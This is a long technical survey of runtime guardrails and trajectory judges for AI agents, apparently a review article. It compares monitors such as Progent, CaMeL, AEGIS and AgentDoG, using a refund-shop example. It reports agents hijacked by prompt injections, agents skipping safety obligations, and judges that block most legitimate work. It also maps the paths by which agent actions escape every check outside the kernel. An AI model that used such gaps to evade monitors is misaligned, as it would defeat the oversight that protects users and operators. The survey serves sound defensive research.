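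Now suppose the shop also requires that every customer who receives a refund eventually gets a confirmation. This is a liveness property, which means that every unfinished run α can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \tau:\; \alpha\,\tau \in P$$

However long the customer has waited, the agent could still send the confirmation next, so the policy never justifies halting the run. If the monitor halts it anyway, the monitor itself prevents the agent from sending the confirmation.

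Adding a deadline helps only partly. The shop could forbid every other action between a refund and its confirmation. This rule is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce it by blocking everything except the confirmation, but it can't make the agent send one.

Schneider's result implies that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce all of them, because some depend on facts it can't observe. "Never refund a chair that the customer has kept" is a safety property, but the tool call doesn't show whether the customer still has the chair.

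Other policies can't be judged from a single run. For example, a shop may want customers to learn nothing about one another's orders. Checking this strictly would require knowing what a customer would have seen if the other orders had been different. A monitor has to enforce a cruder rule instead, such as a ban on putting any value from one customer's record into a message to another customer. This ban may also block messages that reveal nothing.

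### What changes when a monitor can act

Deployed guardrails usually refuse one action and let the run continue, as Claude Code and Codex do. *Edit Automata* (2005), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, studies more capable monitors that can suppress an action, insert another, or do both. These monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

For the confirmation rule, a monitor could hold back the refund until the agent has written the confirmation, then release both. If the agent never writes one, the customer gets neither. Or the monitor could let the refund through and send a standard confirmation itself if the agent tries to finish without one. AgentSpec could be used for this second approach, because one of its triggers fires when the agent declares its task finished and one of its responses runs an action the developer chose in advance.

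A monitor can insert an action only if it can identify which action would fulfil the duty, has permission to take it and succeeds in taking it. A standard email meets these conditions if the mail server is working. A crashed run may never reach the "finished" event, so the shop would also need a separate process that looks for unconfirmed refunds. A duty such as "answer all of the customer's questions" has no standard action to insert, so a guardrail can at best detect the omission. Researchers have begun to test whether trajectory judges can do this.

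### Who writes the rules

A shop can write its refund rules by hand, but this is harder for a general assistant, because its tasks vary and a call that one task needs may be dangerous in another. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. The model can propose changes to the policy as tool results come in.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list turns out to require a post on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy has to grow. A malicious email could try to make it grow too. Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically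 only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A new policy needs approval if it would allow any additional call, so between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink. An injected instruction may fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't add a permission unless the approver accepts it.

The same mechanism could partly make up for the missing running total. After a $400 refund, the model could propose lowering that customer's limit to $100, and Progent would apply the change automatically. But the model isn't required to propose the change, so this would not be a guarantee.

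Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading content that contains prompt injections. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In both tests the system approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case. The guarantee that permissions only shrink therefore had no effect, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. On AgentDojo, the figure was 2.5% when the initial policy was never updated, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so this review may be practical, although users could tire of it, as they did of approval prompts in coding agents.

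*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make errors when they write policies by hand, and that Progent's updates depend on a model filtering out malicious instructions. The second objection holds if approval is automatic. If the approver refuses every expansion of the policy, Progent no longer depends on that filtering, but the agent in the Slack example could never post its summary. Outside evidence is scarce, and Toyoda and colleagues found only one published test in which attackers adapted to a policy-based monitor of this kind. Progent withstood the attacks, but they all used a single template.

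### What the rules cost in completed tasks

Shi and colleagues report that Progent left agents' success on ordinary tasks unchanged or slightly lower. Wang and colleagues measured this effect more clearly when they evaluated AgentSpec, using rules they wrote for a simulated household robot that had to refuse dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. The robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed.

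The results for a coding agent are more mixed. Across 25 categories of risky request, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the researchers found that the agent's programs didn't contain the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary, even though every request was meant to be risky.

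Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The results therefore show that the language can express known hazards, but they show little about how the rules would handle unfamiliar ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules from examples, the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Few of the actions they stopped were safe, but they missed 29% of the dangerous ones.

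### Checking where a value came from

A rule on amounts can't distinguish a $400 figure in the shop's order database from one in a customer's message. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, can make this distinction. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program. An interpreter runs the plan and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the call, its arguments and these records, and returns "allow" or "deny". A second model reads untrusted content but has no access to tools.

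With CaMeL, the shop could require that every refund amount come from the order database. An injection in a customer's message might still change a value that the second model extracts, but this policy would keep that value out of the refund call. Tracking where values come from is a strict, enforceable substitute for the harder task of determining what one person could learn about another.

Accounts differ on whether CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all of the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, while Shi and colleagues list reduced utility among its drawbacks. They also list the need to rebuild the agent around CaMeL. Progent only requires adding a check between an existing agent and its tools.

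When a plan is written in advance, a program can also check every branch of it before the run starts, whereas Schneider's monitor can only observe one run as it unfolds. For example, the program could confirm that every branch that pays a refund then sends a confirmation, assuming that the tools work. *CaMeLoT* pursues this idea by combining CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

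### Two checkers that look for danger

Progent lists what an agent may do and blocks everything else. Many products instead check calls for signs of danger and allow those that show none. This approach is easier to add to an existing agent, but it doesn't protect against dangers that the rules don't describe.

Yuan, Su and Zhao built such a checker in *AEGIS* (2026). It modifies the software an agent uses to communicate with its model, so that each tool call pauses before it runs. The checker extracts all the text in the call's arguments, including text inside nested structures. It compares this text with 22 patterns, covering risks such as database tampering and leaks of personal data, and then applies the developer's policies. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for up to five minutes for a person to decide. AEGIS signs the record of each decision and links it to the previous record,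 so auditors can detect later changes to the log.

AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in the researchers' test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries that used "or" in a way that resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The delay is not a serious objection, since the model itself often takes seconds to respond. The researchers selected the 48 attacks from documented types, so the result shows only that the patterns match known attacks. AEGIS also doesn't cover calls made outside the software it modifies.

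AgentTrust has a larger set of rules and an optional model judge. It rewrites disguised commands in a plainer form and compares them with 42 risk patterns and 170 policy rules. It sends the action for review if the checker fails, but allows it by default if no rule or pattern matches.

Yang tested the rules on 300 cases written during development and on 630 written separately. He also tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, both alone and as a second check on actions the rules did not block.

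| Checker | Dangerous actions missed, 300 cases | Dangerous actions missed, 630 cases | Harmless actions flagged, 300 cases | Harmless actions flagged, 630 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5.4% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Model | 2.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Rules and model | 0.8% | 0.3% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

These definitions differ slightly from the ones used so far. Yang counts a warning on a harmless action as a false alarm, even though the action still runs, and a warning on a dangerous action as a miss.

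The rules took about two milliseconds per action and the model more than a second. Yang concludes that the rules beat the model on every measure, but the model missed fewer dangerous actions on both sets. Using both reduced misses further but increased false alarms. If one action in a thousand were dangerous and the error rates matched those on the 300 cases, adding the model to the rules would catch about 5 more dangerous actions in every 100,000 actions and flag about 6,700 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile for a production database, but so many false alarms would exhaust a developer running the agent on a laptop.

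Yang labelled the 300 cases himself. When one of the 630 cases revealed a missing rule, he added the rule and kept the case in the test, so the results on that set do not measure performance on new cases, as he acknowledges.

AgentTrust also has a tracker for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it outside. Turning the tracker off removed most of the two-millisecond delay but changed none of the accuracy results, because each test case contained only one action. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for or against checking sequences by rule, the part of the design that would matter for the three refunds.

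### Measuring which actions a check receives

These error rates cover only actions that reached the checker. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how many actions do. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tools inside the harness, separate programs, direct network connections, calls to tool servers and scheduled jobs. They consider eight arrangements of controls, from none to a check in the operating system's kernel, the core that programs use to reach files and networks.

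| Where the check sits | Paths checked | Paths blocked | Depends on the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for web-based tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness and gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 |
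| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

These counts come from analysis. Five paths bypass every check outside the kernel, so combining several such checks doesn't cover them. Toyoda and colleagues used documentation to place Progent, AgentSpec and CaMeL in the group that runs inside the agent's process and checks five paths. If that placement is right, Shi and colleagues' assumption about tool calls fails for any agent that can use the paths this group doesn't check.

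To test the analysis, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions through real agent software, with no model choosing them. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or read credentials. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's log.

Checks in the harness and a gateway examined all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a kernel-based control, examined seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Between them, the two placements covered 14 of the 15 actions in this test. The researchers chose the actions, so these proportions don't show how much each placement would cover in normal use.

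The test covered only four of the 15 paths, and the analysis of the rest deserves some caution. ActPlane missed the tool calls even though the analysis lists them as visible from the kernel. The researchers explain that a kernel check sees only the events its developer has connected it to, so 13 is the maximum number of paths it can cover. The table also counts two paths as unchecked when the harness adds its own checks to the gateway, even though the gateway alone may check them, depending on the setup. An extra check shouldn't reduce coverage. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and nothing proves that it is complete.

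Kernel checks alone wouldn't solve the shop's problem. The kernel records a connection to the payment server, but not the customer or the refund amount, so it can't apply a $500 limit as a gateway that reads the refund request can. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

Most of the 15 paths don't exist for a refund agent with five tools and no ability to run programs, and the shop can come close to full coverage by keeping the agent that limited. A coding agent needs many of those paths to do its job. Codex's sandbox blocks some of them. Claude Code deliberately exempts file edits inside the project, so its judge doesn't cover one common path.

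## Benchmark experiments on trajectory judges

Fixed checks can't distinguish three honest returns from three claims for the same chair. Trajectory judges are meant to make that distinction. Several research groups built such judges in 2026 and tested them on labelled runs. The judges' scores depend considerably on when in the run they must give a verdict.

### Three jobs

Let $x$ be the user's task, $a_i$ the agent's $i$-th action and $o_i$ the result that came back. Just before action $a_t$ runs, the history is

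$$h_{t-1} = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

A judge that rules on the next step takes the task, the history and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts:

$$J(x, h_{t-1}, a_t) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{block}, \text{revise}\}$$

"Revise" means that the action doesn't run and the agent has to propose another one based on the judge's feedback. The judge decides without $o_t$ because the action has not run yet.

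A judge that gives early warnings reads the same material but estimates how likely the run is to become dangerous within the next few steps, even if $a_t$ itself is harmless. A judge that labels finished runs reads the whole record, including the last result, and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

A judge that gives its verdict later has more evidence but can prevent less harm. Suppose the customer's three claims all concern one chair. A judge that reads the finished run finds three payments against one order number and correctly labels the run unsafe, but the shop has already overpaid by $800. A judge that checks each step could block the second payment, because the history already shows a refund for that order. An early warning would have to come around the time of the first payment, when the run still looks like an ordinary return.

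### Labelling finished runs

*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a family of judges for finished runs. It defines the label as

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \exists i:\ \text{Unsafe}(a_i, o_i)$$

A run counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step, even if the agent's final message looks harmless. A run in which the agent noticed a trap and avoided it counts as safe. The judge can use earlier steps to assess whether a later one is unsafe.

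Real unsafe runs are rare, so the researchers had language models write them. For each run, their software picked one of 8 sources of risk (such as a prompt injection in a web page), one of 14 ways for the agent to fail and one of 10 kinds of harm. It also decided whether the agent would avoid the risk. Models then wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. Automatic checks discarded nearly half of what the models wrote. The dataset has over 100,000 runs and draws on about 10,000 tools. The researchers used it to fine-tune three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

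They tested the judges on ATBench, a set of 500 runs, half of them unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter version had a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 95.6%. Papers in this field usually combine the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

That gives AgentDoG an F1 of 93.0, against 57.9 for the model it started from and 90.7 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's early conversation filter, never flagged a safe run but missed 93% of the unsafe ones. It often overlooked unsafe steps in the middle of a run, as one would expect from a model trained on chat.

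Separate versions of AgentDoG also diagnose what went wrong. The 4-billion-parameter version correctly identified the source of risk in 82.0% of unsafe runs and the kind of harm in 58.4%, but the agent's failure in only 32.4%. The best scores among five general-purpose models on the same measures were 41.6%, 38.0% and 22.4%, though those models had no training on the paper's categories. An engineer could use AgentDoG to sort incidents by whether the risk came from the user, a web page or a tool, but it would often misidentify what the agent did wrong.

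The researchers add a method for tracing an action back to the steps that led to it. If $\pi$ is the probability that a model assigns to the action $a$, the influence of step $i$ is the amount by which that step raises the log probability:

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi(a \mid h_i) - \log \pi(a \mid h_{i-1})$$

In one example, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name and pays a coworker without asking which one the user meant. AgentDoG ranks that guess among the three most influential steps, while its base model includes the log entry confirming the payment instead. The evidence is limited to three such case studies. The probabilities behind the ranking also come from AgentDoG, not from the agent that acted, so they can't show why the agent acted as it did.

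### Training on the moment of decision

A judge that rules on the next step has to separate a dangerous action from a safe one with the same history. The training method in *StepGuard* creates such pairs. Language models first write an unsafe run in which the agent goes wrong at one designated step. The software keeps everything before that step and has the models rewrite the rest twice, once with the agent refusing and once with it recognizing the risk and finishing the task safely. Since the history is identical, the judge can't learn to classify a run as unsafe by its subject or tools. The method also adds a run that uses the same tools for an innocent purpose.

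This process produced 10,815 usable runs, from which the researchers drew 7,000 training examples. Half of the examples are single steps and half are complete runs, and half of each type are safe. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,000 of these examples. At that stage, the model missed only 9% of unsafe cases but flagged 31% of safe ones.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 examples to reduce the false alarms. The model gives several answers to the same case, and training favors those with above-average rewards. Each answer earns

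$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{verdict correct}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{verdict and source of risk both correct}]$$

where a bracket is 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. The method's novelty is to give larger updates to whichever class the model currently judges worse. If $\Delta$ is accuracy on safe cases minus accuracy on unsafe ones, the weights are, apart from some smoothing,

$$w_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad w_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta, 0)$$

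Ordinary reinforcement learning brought false alarms down to 24.7%, with 11.7% misses. The weighted version had 21.6% false alarms and 13.6% misses. When the weighted judge guarded a working agent, task success was 5.4 points higher than with the ordinary one on the AgentDojo benchmark and 6.7 points higher on AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing environments, while successful attacks rose by only 0.3 points on each.

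The finished StepGuard model averaged an F1 of 83.3 on three benchmarks of complete runs and 84.1 on two benchmarks of single steps. GPT-5.4 scored 84.4 on complete runs, and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored 84.4 on single steps, so the main advantage of the small judge is its cost. On single steps, StepGuard scored 93.0 on the benchmark that mostly involves prompt injections but only 75.2 on the one in which the user's own request is harmful. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests to the training data raised the lower score by 7.8 points, which suggests that a judge's weaknesses largely reflect gaps in its training data.

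### Good on runs, poor on steps

AgentDoG's 4-billion-parameter version and StepGuard both started from the same Qwen3 model. *StepGuard* compares all three.

| Model | F1 on complete runs | F1 on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the starting point | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |

Training on complete runs made AgentDoG better at judging complete runs but lowered its score on individual steps, because it raised too many false alarms. It caught 98.8% of the unsafe actions but also flagged 73.5% of the safe ones. A company that used it to screen an agent's tool calls would block most of the agent's legitimate work.

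AgentDoG's training data may explain this. In its safe runs, the agent meets a threat and then deals with it, and in its unsafe runs the damage is visible afterwards. A judge that has to rule before the action runs may see the threat but not the outcome, and AgentDoG seems to rule the action unsafe because the threat is present. StepGuard's training separates the presence of a risk from the verdict on the next action, since a history can contain a risk while the next action is safe.

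The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. In the same breakdown, AgentDoG has an F1 of 58.6 on individual actions, while the starting model has only 35.8 because it missed 78% of the unsafe ones. On those figures, training on complete runs also helped the model judge individual actions. The two results are hard to reconcile, but AgentDoG's false alarms are a problem in both. The two papers also share authors, who had little reason to make AgentDoG look worse than it is, except that they were introducing its successor.

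A company choosing a judge to block actions should test it on proposed actions, with the record cut off before the result, because a high score on complete runs doesn't show that the judge can decide what to block before the result is known. The company should also look at false alarms separately.

A judge's score on individual steps doesn't determine how many tasks an agent will complete, because the agent can often recover from a block. StepGuard therefore also tests its judge in front of a working agent. On AgentDojo, the judge cut successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and task success rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task success fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. The paper's headline figure, a 77.3% reduction in attacks, combines reductions of 95% on AgentDojo and 56% on AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, where users make harmful requests,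 the judge cut the agent's score for malicious behavior from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

### Warning before the dangerous step

Some runs show signs of trouble well before the harmful action. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. Rereading the whole record before every action becomes slow as the record grows, so DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size numerical summary, which a small neural network updates after each step. A language model converts the text into numbers but generates no text.

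Before an action runs, the network predicts what the summary will look like afterwards. From this prediction it calculates two scores. The hazard score $p^{\text{haz}}_t$ estimates whether the proposed action is itself dangerous, and the prefix score $p^{\text{pre}}_t$ estimates whether the run is heading towards a dangerous action. If the first dangerous action comes at step $t^*$, the training target for the prefix score is

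$$y_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^* - t - 1}{\rho}\right) \quad \text{for } 1 \le t^* - t \le K$$

The target is 1 for the step just before the danger and decreases for earlier steps at a rate that $\rho$ controls. It is zero more than $K$ steps before the danger.

DreamGuard averages the prefix scores over time, so that weak signs can add up, and combines them with the hazard score into an overall risk $S_t$. Its decision is

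$$d_t = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } p^{\text{haz}}_t \ge \lambda_{\text{block}} \\ \text{hold} & \text{otherwise, if } S_t \ge \lambda_{\text{hold}} \\ \text{pass} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A hold also stops the action, but on weaker or accumulated evidence. To set $\lambda_{\text{hold}}$, Lin and colleagues record the highest risk in each of a set of safe runs and choose a threshold that only a small share of these maximums exceed. This controls false alarms per run rather than per action, which is more useful for a long task. It works only if future safe runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

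On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training runs, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. Its successful interventions came an average of 3.6 steps before the danger. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, it intervened in 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. On two other benchmarks, it intervened in 13.6% and 9.8% of safe runs. Lin and colleagues suggest that companies recalibrate the thresholds on their own data, which looks necessary given that the rate of interventions in safe runs rose from 3.7% on SafetyDrift to 29.4% on AgentDojo.

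The SafetyDrift result is also fragile. Every detection and false-alarm rate is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests about 27 test runs of each kind, so a different outcome on one run would change a rate by almost four percentage points. In the early-intervention results, DreamGuard's rate is also a multiple of 1/27, but five competing systems have rates that are multiples of 1/31, so the systems may not have been tested on the same runs.

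A judge that raises alarms indiscriminately will score well on early intervention, because the measure counts an unsafe run as a success if the first alarm comes before the dangerous step, whatever prompted the alarm. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of training, their system interrupted 92.0% of safe runs and warned early in 63.0% of unsafe ones. The full system warned early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

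A halt by Schneider's monitor was justified only when nothing could repair the run, whereas an early warning stops runs that might still have ended well. In DreamGuard's published procedure, a hold ends the run. If the shop used this procedure, an honest customer might lose a refund because the first few messages resembled the start of a fraud. Sending the case to an employee would be a milder response to a forecast.

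### Asking for a better plan

Blocking can also stop legitimate work. If a customer's message contains both a genuine refund request and a hidden instruction, the agent should pay the refund and ignore the instruction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested existing guardrails on prompt injections from the ASB benchmark and found an average recall of 58.6%. Even when a guardrail detected the risk, it stopped fewer than 38% of the attacks, and the agent still completed the user's original task in fewer than 3% of cases.

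The TRIAD framework gives the judge a third option, which is to send the agent's plan back for revision. Before each action, a 9-billion-parameter model called Tri-Guard reads the task, the history, the plan and the available tools. It returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update", with written feedback. For the second refund, the feedback might be that the shop has already refunded this order and that the agent could ask an employee. The harness passes the feedback to the agent, which writes a new plan for the judge to check. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the run ends without the action.

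Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard on 5,288 runs. They took tasks from four published collections, had GPT-5.4 rewrite them as longer conversations, and let agents carry them out in tool environments. They derived each run's label from the task and the tools the agent called. The label was "proceed" for a harmless run, "update" if an injection had hijacked a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the request itself was harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback, and the researchers discarded any feedback whose verdict contradicted the label.

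They tested TRIAD with four different agents and two kinds of prompt injection. They also put an older judge, TS-Guard, into the same feedback loop. The averages over the eight combinations are:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| TRIAD with TS-Guard | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% |

TS-Guard let slightly fewer attacks through, but the agents completed few tasks, so the feedback loop alone doesn't explain the result. The agent also needs a judge that correctly identifies which part of a plan to keep.

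TRIAD's average results overstate how useful it would be for a strong agent facing realistic attacks. In half of the combinations, the attacker writes into the user's own request, which Sun and colleagues treat as a stress test because it is hard to do in practice. When the injection arrived in a tool's result, TRIAD achieved a worthwhile reduction in the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.1, from 27.4% without a guardrail to 11.4%, but raised task completion only from 70.4% to 72.8%. On AgentHarm, it slightly lowered GPT-5.1's combined score for helpfulness and safety, from 80.3 to 79.7.

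### Harm without an unsafe action

If the shop's agent forgets to confirm a refund, no step in the record is wrong, so a definition based on unsafe steps doesn't cover the failure. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such omissions in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, published in October. They use the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety-critical action that the agent should have taken but didn't. For example, an agent may use a secret key legitimately and then leave it where others can read it.

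The paper measured how often coding agents leave obligations unfulfilled or take forbidden actions on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Among GLM-5.3's runs that produced working code, 80.8% failed the security tests. GPT-5.6 Sol read the failed runs and classified the causes. By its count, 56.9% of all the working runs had an unfulfilled obligation and 30.0% had a forbidden action. These add up to 86.9%, which is more than the 80.8% that failed, so at least 6% of the working runs had both.

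The balance between unmet obligations and unsafe actions depends partly on how each failure is described. In one case, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but no check that rejects expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count the missing check as an unmet obligation, but a reviewer could equally count the insecure login code as an unsafe action. A model classified the failures, and a different reader might classify them differently. The share of runs with security failures doesn't depend on this choice.

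For a more careful test, the researchers collected 5,684 runs by four models on established software benchmarks and selected 240. Of these, 120 contain a total of 339 unfulfilled obligations, and the rest contain none. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the labels, and two engineers independently corrected them. Before discussing their differences, the engineers agreed on the complete list of labels for 82.2% of runs.

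Each judge had to list the agent's outstanding obligations. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall of the 14 existing models, 49.0%, but it also reported obligations in 21% of the runs that had none. No existing model produced a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs with obligations. AgentDoG 1.5, a newer version of the Shanghai judge, found 1.8% of the obligations, and Llama Guard 3 found none. This comparison is somewhat unfair to specialized judges, which learned to classify runs rather than write lists. But AgentDoG 1.5 reported any obligations in only 27% of the runs that had them, so the list format can't fully explain its low recall.

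The models did worse when an obligation arose early. Average recall for five of them was 42.8% when at most four actions followed the first obligation, and 25.5% when more than sixteen did. Average recall also fell from 58.3% for runs with one obligation to 23.6% for runs with five. A judge is therefore least likely to notice that temporary accounts are still open when an agent opens several of them at the start of a long job.

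Feng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic runs. It found 57.5% of the obligations, produced a complete and correct list for 21.7% of the affected runs, and made false reports in 11% of the clean ones. In the most useful experiment, they applied the model when an agent tried to finish. A judge can rule on that attempt as on any other action, and any obligation still unmet at that point needs immediate attention. The model's list served as a "revise" verdict, and the agent had one chance to act on it.

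On 186 SusVibes tasks, the judge raised the number of solutions that both worked and passed the security tests from 12 (6.5%) to 28 (15.1%), while the number of working solutions fell by one. A plain reminder to recheck for security problems raised the number of secure solutions only to 15, and advice from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 23. Most tasks still ended without a secure solution, mainly because the agent's code didn't work in the first place. A judge is worth using for duties that, unlike the shop's confirmations, nobody listed in advance.

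### How the tests were made

Most of these judges learned from runs that never happened.

| Judge | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | Over 100,000 runs | Language models wrote the runs |
| StepGuard | 7,000 steps and runs | Language models wrote the runs |
| DreamGuard | Runs from SafetyDrift | An existing benchmark |
| Tri-Guard | 5,288 runs | Agents carried out rewritten benchmark tasks |
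| Feng and colleagues' judge | 40,000 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the runs |

Synthetic runs let researchers cover rare dangers, but the researchers also choose the mix of dangers. In StepGuard's pool of usable runs, 63% involve a prompt injection in outside content, and all eight sources of risk lie outside the agent. Anthropic tuned its judge mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes, in which nobody misleads the agent. A high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a judge can catch those failures.

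The test sets contain synthetic runs too. The same process produced ATBench and AgentDoG's training data, though with separate sets of tools. Four language models voted on the labels for ATBench's 500 runs. They disagreed on 227, which two people then reviewed independently. People also checked a fifth of the 273 unanimous labels and found no errors. If the four models make the same mistakes, some of the unchecked labels may still be wrong. Three of the four are also among the models tested, which could favor them, although one of the three, QwQ, missed 72% of the unsafe runs.

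AgentDoG's score also varies between versions of the test. Its own paper reports an F1 of 93.0 on ATBench, while *StepGuard* reports 68.8 for the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG on a version with 1,000 cases. The untrained Qwen3 model's score fell by a similar amount, from 57.9 to 32.3, so probably either the larger set is harder or the two teams posed the question differently.

The StepGuard researchers checked for overlap between training and test data by measuring how closely each test instruction resembled its nearest training instruction. Near-duplicates were very rare. Tool descriptions overlapped more, so the researchers retrained an early version without the 186 examples whose tools most resembled those in the test set. Average F1 barely changed, from 80.9 to 81.1. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the scores, but the synthetic runs may still share a style that real ones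 lack.

The best check on that is a set of 100 runs from a separate dataset, published by Nvidia, which the same team labelled by hand. StepGuard caught 88% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones, while AgentDoG judged only 57% of all the runs correctly. The sample is small, but it is probably a better guide than ATBench to what a new user would see.

In each of ATBench, the Nvidia sample and the obligations benchmark, half of the runs are unsafe, which makes precision higher than it would be if unsafe runs were rare. If only one run in a thousand were unsafe, about one in a hundred of AgentDoG's alarms would be correct, given its error rates on ATBench. That might be tolerable for choosing which finished runs an employee reads, but not for stopping payments.

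Delay varies much more than accuracy does. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per call, which added 2.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, or about 7% of the total time. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 0.025 seconds for DreamGuard, about a second for AgentDoG 1.5, and between 5 and 19 seconds for two judges that reason in writing. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice 0.6 seconds, but the same delay on each of a coding agent's 300 commands adds three minutes. A "revise" verdict takes longer than a block because the agent has to write a new plan and the judge has to read it.

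### The full record as a test condition

AgentDoG, StepGuard, DreamGuard and Tri-Guard all read tool results as well as actions. Anthropic's judge doesn't receive tool results or the agent's own prose. The main comparisons in these papers change the judge or its training but not the record it reads, so they provide little evidence for or against Anthropic's choice to leave them out.

The training methods also assume that the judge sees the full record. Half of StepGuard's reward depends on naming the source of the risk, and a judge can't identify an injection in a web page it never reads. Tri-Guard gives the agent feedback on how to change its plan, so Tri-Guard needs to see the plan. A judge with a partial record would have to check whether the user authorized the action instead. A benchmark that gives credit for diagnosing the attack would understate how well such a judge protects the user.

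These scores also don't capture the risk that hostile text in a tool's result will sway the judge, a risk that Codex's reviewer shares. In TRIAD's tests, the attacker tries to steer the agent, and *StepGuard* lists attackers who adapt to the defense as outside the scope of its evaluation. The attack success rates therefore measure how these judges perform when attackers aren't specifically trying to fool them.

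## How far a model's grades can be trusted

A grader works only after a run has ended, so its mistakes mislead developers instead of letting a harmful action through. If it passes too many bad runs, the shop may release a refund agent that works worse than the old one. If it fails too many good runs, engineers lose days looking for faults that don't exist.

### Grading the result or the steps

A grader can check the final state of the environment, the steps the agent took, or both. In the refund example, a final-state check looks in the database for one refund of the right amount. It would pass an agent that skipped the identity check, because the database looks the same either way. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, criticizes the usual tests in its field for ignoring how the agent reached the final state, even in runs of hundreds of steps.

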